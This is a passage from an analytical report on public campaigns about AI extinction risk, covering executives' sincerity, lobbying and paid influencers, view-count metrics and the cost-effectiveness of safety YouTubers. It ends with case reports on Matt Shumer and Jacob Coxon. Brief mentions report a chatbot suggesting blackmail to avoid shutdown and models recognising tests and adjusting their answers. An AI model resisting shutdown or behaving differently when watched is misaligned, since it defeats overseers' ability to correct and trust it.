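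Jacob Coxon told Axios that he no longer gains from a higher valuation of Anthropic, because he left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested (become his to keep). He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he argues for slowing development down, which would probably not raise the value of that holding.

Kokotajlo took a larger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed refusing would cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the equity away.

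These decisions are good evidence that Coxon and Kokotajlo mean what they say, but much weaker evidence that executives who have stayed and grown rich do. Swoboda and colleagues point out that companies in dangerous industries, such as tobacco, have usually played risks down, and that OpenAI whistleblowers accused the company of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators. A company that wanted to advertise its dangers would have little reason to stop them. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while warnings were spreading, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise.

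Even a sincere warning can help sales, so the executives' private beliefs wouldn't settle the matter. A better test would compare funding, hiring and share prices after a company issues a warning with those at similar companies that stay quiet. Natasha Lennard (2026) mentions in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks fell during September's round of warnings. A few days of losses are weak evidence about the long run, but they don't suggest that the warnings worked as advertising.

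Weiss-Blatt also accuses campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky of making panic their product and source of income. Coxon's lost equity has no bearing on that accusation. A campaigner's salary does depend on donors staying worried, just as an industry lobbyist's depends on companies staying worried about regulation, but the arguments of both still need an answer.

### Attention to present harms

Lennard's main argument doesn't depend on whether the executives are sincere. Their warnings came as Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms, and she thinks talk of extinction gave companies a convenient way to avoid discussing such harms. El Louadi adds that people may come to accept present damage as necessary to prevent an apocalypse, while officials spend their time designing rules for a system that doesn't exist.

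Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument formally. The first claim is that talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these four effects draw attention away from the harms of today's AI. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

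They find little support at any of these stages. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as extinction became a news story. The philosophers concede that some choices compete. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data might do nothing about existential risk.

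One of the seven philosophers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which funds creators to cover these risks. The reasoning doesn't depend on his employer. The examples show that politicians dealt with immediate harms while people were also talking about extinction, but not whether politicians would have done more without that talk. Most of the examples also date from 2023 and 2024, before the recent wave of creator campaigns.

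Randomised experiments can test whether a warning makes individuals care less about present harms. For institutions, the useful evidence would be records of how legislators, regulators and funders divided their time and money before and after the warnings became prominent. A company document that recommended talking about extinction to change the subject would strongly support Lennard's suspicion about timing.

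### Who gains from regulation

Sacks calls the network of donors, nonprofits and researchers behind the warnings a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry or company bends regulation to its own advantage. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, Michael LaBossiere (2026) explains that this would happen through frightened governments imposing rules that rich AI companies can meet but new competitors can't.

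Some facts fit this. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who have funded AI safety groups for years, both invested early in Anthropic. Anthropic has also supported state laws on AI safety that other companies opposed.

Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had backed exemptions for smaller companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which includes Anthropic but excludes nearly all start-ups. The theory fits the campaign groups even less well. ControlAI's proposed ban would stop Anthropic's most ambitious work along with everyone else's. Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would be a strange thing for an investor to want if he cared mainly about his stake.

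The texts of particular bills could largely settle this dispute. On a given bill, Sacks has a strong case against a company that lobbies for licences or testing requirements only the largest laboratories can afford, but a weak one if the duties increase with a company's size. Neither result would show whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs.

### Super PACs and the case for acceleration

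Much of the industry's political money is spent opposing the kind of regulation that Sacks says the warnings promote. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. The network has $100 million and backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports friendly candidates from both parties and shares Sacks's approach to regulation.

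Reports of how much it has raised vary. Everything-PR, a trade site, reports more than $125 million for 2025, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports at least $50 million from the Brockmans, the search company Perplexity, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The larger figure may include pledges.

The network's advocacy arm, Build American AI, concentrates on issues rather than candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its plan for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in favour of federal rather than state rules. In its advertisements, the group asks people to help the industry "beat China" and keep jobs in America, and to leave their contact details. The advertisements give viewers a different danger to worry about, and a reason to build AI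 faster, without answering the claim that superintelligence could kill people.

Build American AI is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Election filings show that it had received $500,000 from the super PAC Leading the Future by the end of 2025. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, said that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI maintains that Brockman gave in a personal capacity. Hashim reported in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* that by May 2026 the company was publicly distancing itself from the super PAC and promising to help pass a state AI bill.

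AI companies have funded more than one side. Meta has its own super PACs for state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a network that favours stronger safeguards. Public First competed with Leading the Future in that spring's primaries, and both networks ran advertisements funded by money from the AI industry.

### The $5,000 TikTok offer

The best-known claim about paid optimism is that a nonprofit partly funded by Brockman offered creators $5,000 for a single TikTok video. It comes from a Wired investigation, which The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* summarises in Russian. Wired's sources were an employee of the marketing agency SM4 and several popular creators who had received offers.

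According to Wired, Build American AI paid for the two-phase campaign. In the first phase, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. One of them, Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted on 1 April 2026 about investing in American technology. Her post carried an advertising label but didn't name the sponsor. When The Insider checked later, the post had a new line about a partnership with Build American AI.

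The second phase was about China. Marketing agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technological progress as a threat to Americans. In the suggested script, the creator says she has just learned that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI, and worries that it might get her children's personal data and take American jobs. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes the same two phases and offers of thousands of dollars per video, but it relies on the same investigation and so isn't independent confirmation.

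The evidence therefore supports the claim, with two qualifications. The $5,000 was offered through agencies, which doesn't prove that any particular creator accepted it. Brockman's documented gifts went to Leading the Future, so his money reached the nonprofit only indirectly. OpenAI and Palantir denied funding either organisation.

A second investigation suggests a larger and less visible market. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to promote articles, mostly ones favourable to the AI industry. Philip Dowdell, who wrote it, found shortened links that passed through a tracking address and traced the address to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for each click or sign-up. He counted at least two dozen AI campaigns. Some promoted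 the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". Only three articles were cautious about AI.

Dowdell inferred the payments from the links and an old copy of Urban Legend's terms. Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship, though one labelled advertisement mentioned Build American AI. The campaigns had several aims, since many of the articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", and Brockman would presumably not want to fund those attacks. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a critic of AI companies, so it also has an interest in the story.

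AI safety groups mostly fund a creator's training, channel or video, while Urban Legend pays for each click on a post's link, whatever people think of it afterwards. Leading the Future's budget is much larger than what the Future of Life Institute plans to spend on creators, but most of the super PAC's money is for elections. It is unclear which side spends more on creators because no total is available for Build American AI's payments to influencers.

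### Uncertainty as a position

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, thinks AI increases some existential risks, including nuclear war, but that the material danger lies in the weapons. People with views like this often conclude that society should deal with human recklessness and malice and worry less about a machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty and accept part of it, since better regulation and more careful developers would reduce many serious risks. But they argue that people would need to study the extreme scenarios to know which human failings matter most. If every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the advice to prevent human failings is true but too general to be useful.

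Hank Green doubts that AI would kill everyone but still takes the warnings seriously. This position is coherent, since someone can think an outcome unlikely and still want the public to hear about it. But it is harder to convey in a sponsored video with a campaign group's call to action, because viewers may reasonably assume that the presenter shares the sponsor's conclusion.

The 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is about uncertainty. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January and opened in American cinemas in March. Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. He interviews people who fear extinction, then people who expect AI to cure diseases and end scarcity, and then the heads of leading laboratories, including Sam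 Altman and Dario Amodei.

Roher ends up as an "apocaloptimist", someone who accepts that AI could bring either disaster or enormous benefits and thinks people can still influence which. The word describes an attitude more than a forecast. The film's hopeful call for public involvement doesn't specify a policy, so a viewer who shares that attitude could support a ban on superintelligence, a modest safety law or faster development under American control.

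## Platform data: how many people the warnings reach and which posts spread

Sponsors on both sides usually measure the attention they pay for by the number of views, which platforms publish beside most posts. But each platform defines a view differently, and none of these totals is the number of people who saw the post.

### What counts as a view

YouTube made its rule for counting views much looser on 24 August 2026. It now counts a view from a video's first frame in every format, even when the video autoplays because someone's cursor is resting on it on the home page (YouTube, 2026). It had already dropped the minimum watch time for Shorts, its videos of up to three minutes, in March 2025, and it also counts replays of a Short.

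Creators can still see the previous measure, now called "engaged views", in their own statistics, but the public counter now uses the looser rule. An engaged view requires someone to click on the video or keep watching beyond the first few seconds. YouTube never said how many seconds a long video needed, though Tubefilter, a trade publication, repeats a rumour that it was about 30. The new rule isn't retroactive, so the counter on a 2025 video adds views under the old rule to views under the new one. Anyone who compares such a video's total from March 2026 with its total from October will probably overestimate how much its audience has grown.

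TikTok tells advertisers that it counts a view each time a video starts to play, excluding replays. Digiday's *YouTube Shorts view count update wins over brands* reports that YouTube Shorts, TikTok and Instagram Reels now all measure views the same way. None of them requires a minimum watch time, but they may still treat replays differently. One agency executive told Digiday that brands should also look at watch time, shares and comments.

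A post on X can gain a view without a video being played. According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who sees a post counts as a view, including the person who wrote it. Someone who sees the post on a laptop and later on a phone counts twice. X describes the figure to software developers as the number of times a post appeared on a user's screen, which includes people who scrolled straight past.

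Adding up views across platforms, or across videos on one platform, counts the same person every time they produce a view. Suppose someone sees a post about AI and extinction twice on X, lets a TikTok clip about it start before swiping away, and rests their cursor on a YouTube thumbnail long enough to start the video. That person has produced four views but may not have taken in a single sentence. According to YouTube, Shorts alone average 200 billion views a day, which is more than 20 for every person alive.

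YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* also explains that some plays of a video as an advertisement add to its public view count, so a sponsor can buy part of a video's apparent popularity. Undercounts are less common but do happen. In August 2025 many creators saw their views fall sharply, and Geerling (2025), in *YouTube views are down (don't panic)*, reports that YouTube traced the drop to viewers with ad blockers, who were presumably still watching.

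### The most-watched warnings

Published totals for the best-known videos about AI risk mostly come from before August 2026. Two of the largest are for videos by AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The channel's first long video, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", retells the "AI 2027" scenario. Its second is about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler". Chana Messinger (2025) gives both videos' totals for December 2025 in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, and Messinger and Floyd (2026) updated them in March 2026 in *New Video*.

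| Video or channel | Views | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's own YouTube channel, all views in 2025 and 2026 | just over 8,000 | April 2026 |
| One paid collaboration with ControlAI | 1.6 million | April 2026 |
| SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI | 1.8 million | April 2026 |
| Species, video on an Anthropic experiment | 10 million | April 2026 |
| AI in Context, "AI 2027" video | 8.9 million, then over 10 million | December 2025, March 2026 |
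| AI in Context, "MechaHitler" video | 2.7 million, then over 3 million | December 2025, March 2026 |

The figures for ControlAI and Species come from The Philadelphia Inquirer. The videos ControlAI sponsored did far better than its own, but it's hard to say how much the warning itself attracted people, because many of SciShow's regular viewers would have watched an episode on another subject. A fair test would compare the sponsored episode with unsponsored SciShow episodes released at about the same time.

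Drew Spartz's channel, Species, had more than 300,000 subscribers when the newspaper reported on it. Its biggest video had over 30 views per subscriber, so most of the audience must have come from beyond its subscribers. The "AI 2027" video also reached far beyond any existing following. Messinger's team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views.

Watch time gives a better idea of how seriously people took these videos. By December 2025, viewers had spent about 1.4 million hours on the "AI 2027" video, or a little over nine minutes per view, which is enough to hear a good part of an argument. The second video's 419,000 hours give almost the same average. Messinger reports that the average view covered 29% of the first video and 35% of the second. These averages combine people who watch to the end with people who leave almost immediately.

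A channel's total view count can also mislead because some of its videos may be about something else. One estimate credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views. A critic pointed out that this was the total for the institute's channel, that three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war accounted for about 12 million of those views, and that the podcast itself had about a million.

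### What a dollar buys

That estimate comes from *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), in which Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, a co-founder of the Frame Fellowship, tried to work out how much attention donors get for their money. They weren't neutral, since Chen's organisation, Manifund, helps to fund such videos and was considering a fellowship for creators.

The study measures attention in viewer-minutes, where one viewer-minute is one minute of a video watched by one viewer. This removes the worst problem with views, because someone who leaves after a second adds almost nothing. Abramovitch multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share that people watched on average. When a creator didn't supply data, he assumed a share of 33%, which is close to what AI in Context later reported. He then multiplied the result by three weights:

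quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and higher for someone with more money, talent or influence. Abramovitch expected most values to fall between 1 and 10, but suggested that a video seen only by the US president might have a weight of a billion. Fidelity covers how important a message is and how well the video gets it across. The average Robert Miles video scores 1, so if two minutes of another video are worth one minute of his, that video scores 0.5.

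Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the scorer wants viewers to hear. Someone who most wants people to take up careers in AI safety, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a "pause AI" video 0.5. A video in favour of building AI as fast as possible might get −1. Two people who agree on the facts could therefore give the same video opposite scores. Abramovitch invited readers to enter their own values.

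Finally, he divided by cost. This included salaries and the market value of unpaid work, minus whatever the channel earned from advertising and sponsors.

Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's channel. He put the cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, which gives 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weighting. Miles had an audience weight of 12 and a fidelity weight of 1, because he was the standard for fidelity. He scores about 379 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar if his alignment weight is 1, and about 190 if it is 0.5. The study seems to have used 1, because another creator complained that his own channel's overall weight of 0.2 was 60 times lower than Miles's, which implies an overall weight of 12 for Miles.

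For comparison, a 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost about $8 million and reached 120 million Americans. That is 60 million viewer-minutes, or roughly 8 per dollar, excluding production costs. Promoting an existing video on YouTube also buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global income of $6 an hour to watch would buy 10.

Before weighting, Miles's videos are about four times as cost-effective as the Super Bowl. Weighting the scores by a judgement about who is watching raises this to about 16 times, because Abramovitch gave the Super Bowl's mostly American audience a weight of only 3.

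That judgement has a narrow basis. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or could name, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at Mox or at a regular social evening called Taco Tuesday. People whom Miles drew into the field are much more likely to be there than people who watched one of his videos and forgot about it.

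Abramovitch also used income as a rough guide, which would make the average American count as much as about seven average people. This may suit a donor who wants to recruit researchers, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well warnings reach the general public. A video that attracts a thousand computer science students can outrank one that attracts several thousand people who had never heard of the subject.

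### Disputed minutes and disputed dollars

The costs are as uncertain as the weights. Miles replied to the study in the comments on its Effective Altruism Forum copy, *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*. His own statistics showed 46.4 million viewer-minutes, and he thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. That gives roughly 155 viewer-minutes per dollar, nearly five times the original estimate. He also estimated another 97 million minutes for his appearances on Computerphile, which would raise the total to about 480 viewer-minutes per dollar.

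Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include what Miles could have earned in another job. This is reasonable because a creator who works for nothing now may not always do so. The Computerphile figure has the opposite problem, since it counts the minutes but not what Computerphile spent making the videos. Another commenter noted that some of the $300,000 had paid for projects other than videos. Depending on these choices, estimates for the same decade of Miles's work range from about 32 to about 480 viewer-minutes per dollar.

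Michaël Trazzi, who makes a YouTube podcast called The Inside View and posts clips about AI risk on TikTok, had a more serious complaint. The study listed 18 viewer-minutes per dollar for his TikTok clips, but he recalculated the figure as 389. He argued that the study had underestimated his viewing time by a factor of ten and counted $24,000 in costs, when he had done only four weeks of work on a grant that paid $2,000 a week.

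Abramovitch defended the cost figure and raised it to $26,000, arguing that Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and that his time was worth $2,000 a week whether or not anyone paid him. He said he had treated every creator the same way. He also said he had asked Trazzi for viewer-minutes but received only view counts, so he estimated the minutes from those. Trazzi replied that watch time is hard to extract from TikTok, that the request had come on the day of publication, and that nobody had followed up.

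Abramovitch's cost and Trazzi's corrected total of 4.15 million minutes give a figure of 160, so Trazzi was right about the larger part of the error. The remaining gap between 160 and 389 depends mostly on whether to count the weeks he worked without pay.

The weights could still cancel out the correction to the score for Trazzi's TikTok account. The study gave the account an overall weight of 0.1, which would reduce the score from 160 to 16. Trazzi's own weights come to about 1 and would leave it at 160. He had halved his original fidelity weight after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok properly engage with anything.

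Counting minutes watched rather than people reached also affects the study's ranking. Under the formula, 4 million people watching for an hour (240 million minutes) count for more than 100 million people watching for two minutes (200 million). One commenter preferred the 100 million, arguing that a video can make its most important points first. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that comparison, but said he'd choose the long video if it had 5 or 6 million viewers. He asked when anyone had last acted because of a one-minute clip.

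When the commenter Michael Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36. Miles had 7. Spartz argued for long videos because advertisers pay more for them. He put the price at $3 to $10 per thousand views, or 10 to 100 times the price for short videos. Advertisers have a financial reason to judge this correctly, but they value views for the sales they might bring. A short clip that wouldn't persuade a viewer to buy anything might still teach them that some scientists fear extinction.

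A single hit can also make a channel look better than it is. Messinger calculated that each hour of viewing cost 80,000 Hours $0.11 for the "AI 2027" video and $0.39 for the next one, or about 545 and 154 viewer-minutes per dollar. She had warned in the discussion of Abramovitch's study to expect later videos to do less well. The study also doesn't include channels that failed early, so a donor who funded ten new creators would probably get worse results than the study reports.

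### Watching is not persuasion

Even a perfect count of viewer-minutes would measure only how long people had the video on. One commenter compared it to counting the mosquito nets a charity distributes when the aim is to prevent malaria. Abramovitch accepted that he was really interested in thought, career changes, protests and letters to politicians, and called viewer-minutes an imperfect proxy.

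Trazzi suggested tracking how often people do what a video asks. His best example was Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel that made a whole video about emailing politicians with ControlAI's online tool. According to Trazzi, the video got 80,000 views and led to 2,000 emails. Rational Animations' collaboration with ControlAI had far more views but led to fewer emails. Trazzi thought this was because Siliconversations had talked about almost nothing else in its video.

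Trazzi calculated a rate of at least 2.5% actions per view, but neither emails nor views count individual people. The totals in ControlAI's impact report imply an average of more than five messages per person. If that ratio held for the Siliconversations video, the 2,000 emails came from fewer than 400 people, or about one for every 200 views. The video still prompted people to act, which a ranking by viewer-minutes would not show. The two videos also reached different audiences, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

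A mailing list comes closer to a count of people, since most people sign up only once. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* puts ControlAI's list at more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, and the analysis estimates that these emails alone persuaded 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign the group's statement. Most of the campaign's parliamentary support came from ControlAI staff briefing politicians directly.

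The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about such risks, proposed counting changed minds instead. His organisation had surveyed people who saw its articles and videos and reported that 22% came to regard AI as an existential risk and continued to do so. It multiplied such rates by the size of its audience and claimed to have changed about 1.8 million minds. He conceded that the audience figures relied mostly on newspaper circulation and might be too high. The 22% may also not apply to the wider audience, because survey participants read what the researchers gave them, while someone who buys a newspaper can skip the article.

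### "Blackmail", "murder" and other explanations of success

Spartz credits the success of his 10-million-view video to changing "blackmail" to "murder" in its title. A chatbot had suggested blackmail as a way to avoid being shut down, and "murder" came from a detail he found deep in Anthropic's research paper.

He may be right, but one case can't show it. After the change, everyone saw the new title, so there is no comparison group for the second wave of viewers. YouTube might have started recommending the video because AI was in the news that week, or because earlier viewers had watched to the end. Creators often change the titles of videos that are doing badly, and some of those videos would have recovered anyway. Creators are also less likely to talk at events about title changes that made no difference.

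AI in Context had a more mixed experience with titles. Messinger calls constant testing of titles and thumbnails crucial to the success of the "AI 2027" video, but she found that attention-grabbing phrases such as "dark reign" didn't necessarily do better. Her team used a YouTube feature that shows different versions of a title or thumbnail to different viewers. Published results from such tests on many videos about AI risk would be much better evidence than any single success.

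The subject probably helped. Messinger notes that a BBC World Service video about "AI 2027" did exceptionally well for its channel, and that the science YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan made one that got 8.1 times her usual audience. Comparing a video with its creator's average is a sensible way to account for channel size, but Messinger picked these examples after they had succeeded. Other videos about the scenario may have done badly without anyone mentioning them.

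Recommendations from well-known people seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Hank Green urged his followers to watch the "MechaHitler" video, then watch it again so that YouTube would show it to everyone. Messinger couldn't see an effect on views, though many commenters said they had subscribed because of Green. Only 4% of the "AI 2027" video's traffic, and 1.1% of its successor's, came from outside YouTube. People share these videos in group chats, but YouTube's recommendations and search results appear to bring in nearly all the other viewers.

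### Experiments with negative headlines

Much better evidence on wording comes from Upworthy, an American website known for highly shareable stories. Between 2013 and 2015 it routinely wrote several headlines for the same story, showed each to a random group of visitors and recorded which got the most clicks. Because chance decided who saw which headline, a difference in clicks must come from the headline or from luck, and luck averages out over enough tests.

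*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed 22,743 of these experiments, which covered about 105,000 versions of stories. Visitors had seen these versions 370 million times and clicked on them 5.7 million times. The researchers used a standard word list to count the positive and negative words in each headline. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

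The 2.3% increase is relative to a low click rate. People clicked on about 1.5% of the headlines they saw, or 154 in every 10,000, so one more negative word would add three or four clicks. That would matter to a publisher with hundreds of millions of readers, but it is far too small to explain how a failed video reached 10 million views. Robertson's team estimated an average effect across thousands of stories, so a particular word could still have a much larger effect in a particular title.

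In Upworthy's headlines, words associated with sadness increased clicks, words associated with fear slightly reduced them, and words associated with anger made no clear difference. A headline about human extinction is more frightening than sad. If Upworthy's readers were typical, a creator who added frightening words to a title might lose viewers.

This finding may not apply directly to AI videos. Upworthy's visitors were choosing articles more than a decade ago, and probably few of those articles were about technology that might kill them. YouTube also decides whom to show a video to partly by how long earlier viewers watched, while the experiments measured only clicks. "Blackmail" and "murder" are both negative words, so swapping one for the other might not change the count that Robertson's team used.

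Plain language may matter as much as negativity. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, examined more than 30,000 headline experiments from The Washington Post and Upworthy and found that readers preferred simpler headlines with more common words. This fits Jeffrey Ladish's advice to creators to avoid terms such as "recursive self-improvement". It is also another possible explanation for Spartz's success, since "murder" is a more familiar word than "blackmail".

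### How much of the coverage is alarming

Researchers use content analysis to find out what people who follow AI online usually see, which none of these experiments shows. They sort a large sample of articles or posts by subject and tone. Few content analyses count existential risk separately. Most combine it with other risks or measure only whether the tone is positive or negative, so a story about extinction and one about a biased hiring tool can be counted the same way. Researchers have also studied newspapers far more than videos, because text is easier to collect and sort.

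Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2025), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 5,846 news articles from the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the launch, AI coverage grew tenfold, gave more attention to experts and political leaders, and connected AI more closely with dangers and risks. The kinds of threat journalists described also changed. The sample ends around the time of the 2023 statement on extinction, well before campaign groups began to train and pay large numbers of creators.

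Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, found that impending danger was also a prominent theme in British headlines about AI from early 2023, alongside explanations of what the technology was or how to use it. Headlines tend to be more dramatic than the articles under them, so this may exaggerate how alarming the coverage was overall.

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 30 years of New York Times coverage and counted fears of losing control of AI separately. Articles were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, but worries about loss of control had grown in the most recent years studied. Repeating the analysis on YouTube transcripts from 2025 and 2026 would measure how much of what people hear about AI on the platform concerns extinction, which view counts can't do.

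Such a study would need to report its results both per video and per view. If one video in fifty is about extinction but those videos get half the views, a count of videos would badly understate how often people see the topic. The study would also need to sample from all videos about AI, because a sample of channels that specialise in AI risk would contain a lot of alarm, and one of technology reviewers a lot of enthusiasm.

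Practical advice is the least studied of the three. When Messinger and Floyd released AI in Context's video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026, they said they could have done better before at making the next steps clear and had tried harder this time. They built a web page for viewers who wanted to learn more, gain skills or find opportunities. One commenter who liked the video wanted the page to include things to do for people who weren't going to work in AI safety, such as where to donate or how to meet others.

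## Case reports: two viral posts and an attack on an executive's home

Viewing totals are weak evidence of how a single warning spreads or what people do after seeing it. Journalists covered three events of 2026 closely enough to reconstruct them: a February essay about jobs, an April firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home and a researcher's September resignation. Cases like these can show that something is possible, establish the order of events and rule out explanations that don't fit the dates.

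### Matt Shumer's essay about jobs

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, the chief executive of an AI company, posted an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening", which warned about job losses rather than extinction. He argued that earlier waves of automation left people other jobs to move into, so a factory worker could retrain for office work and a shop worker could move into logistics. But AI, he said, is "a general substitute for cognitive work" and is also improving at whatever people might retrain for.

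Shumer cited Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He thought AI capable of massive disruption could exist by the end of 2026, though the effects would take longer to spread through the economy. He advised readers to get their finances in order.

According to Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?*, the essay got 33 million views and 53,000 likes, or about one like for every 620 views.

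Critics accused Shumer of using AI to write the essay and of writing it to promote his business, and people often treated the two accusations as one. Jeffrey Bilbro, an editor at the website Front Porch Republic, called the essay "AI-generated word salad" from someone with an interest in hype. Tim Rice of the conservative Daily Wire mocked Shumer as a man who sells AI tools and tells people that their only way out is to buy them. Shumer's business does give him an interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't prove that he wrote the essay as an advertisement, and Bilbro's remark doesn't prove that a machine wrote it.

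The Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle responded to the authorship charge by arguing that if AI-written text could convince so many people, they should take the essay's thesis more seriously. Her argument only weakly supports Shumer, because writing a persuasive essay is one task and his claim covered nearly all office work. Harry Khachatrian, a software engineer who reviews films for the Washington Examiner, disputed the claim itself, saying that AI helps in some areas but isn't replacing senior engineers. His objection doesn't depend on whether Shumer used AI to write the essay or had something to sell.

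### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In the first of seven posts, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private.

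Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish news report, translates the rest of the thread, which got less attention. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how serious the risks were. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks but wanted to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. Still, he was optimistic about coordination, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace. He added that preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

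Coxon didn't accuse either company of specific wrongdoing. He told Axios he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He worried that competition would lead teams to skip steps. He also said models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them and take this into account in their answers.

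The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted it would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle, since he had revealed no private information. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes both and largely agrees. She wants emails, examples or a proposed law that the public and regulators could act on. She also suggests that a post with few details may have made it easier for other researchers to speak, because they wouldn't feel obliged to bring proof.

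The complaint about evidence is fair if Coxon's post is judged as an exposé. But he was mostly reporting what his colleagues believe, and they could confirm that themselves.

Several did so almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, who said more senior employees were generally more concerned. Joe Benton, a third, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

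These replies are strong evidence that some people building AI hold this belief, but they don't show how many do. Marks's remark about seniority is based on an impression rather than a survey. The replies also aren't independent evidence of the danger itself, because they come from colleagues who work in the same building and read the same papers.

The dates changed as people repeated the story, so someone who read only a summary could easily have come away with the wrong forecast. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036, but *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, summarises it as "this decade", which brings the danger forward by about six years. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) made the opposite change, turning Coxon's "by the end of the decade" into "within 10 years".

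### How far the post spread

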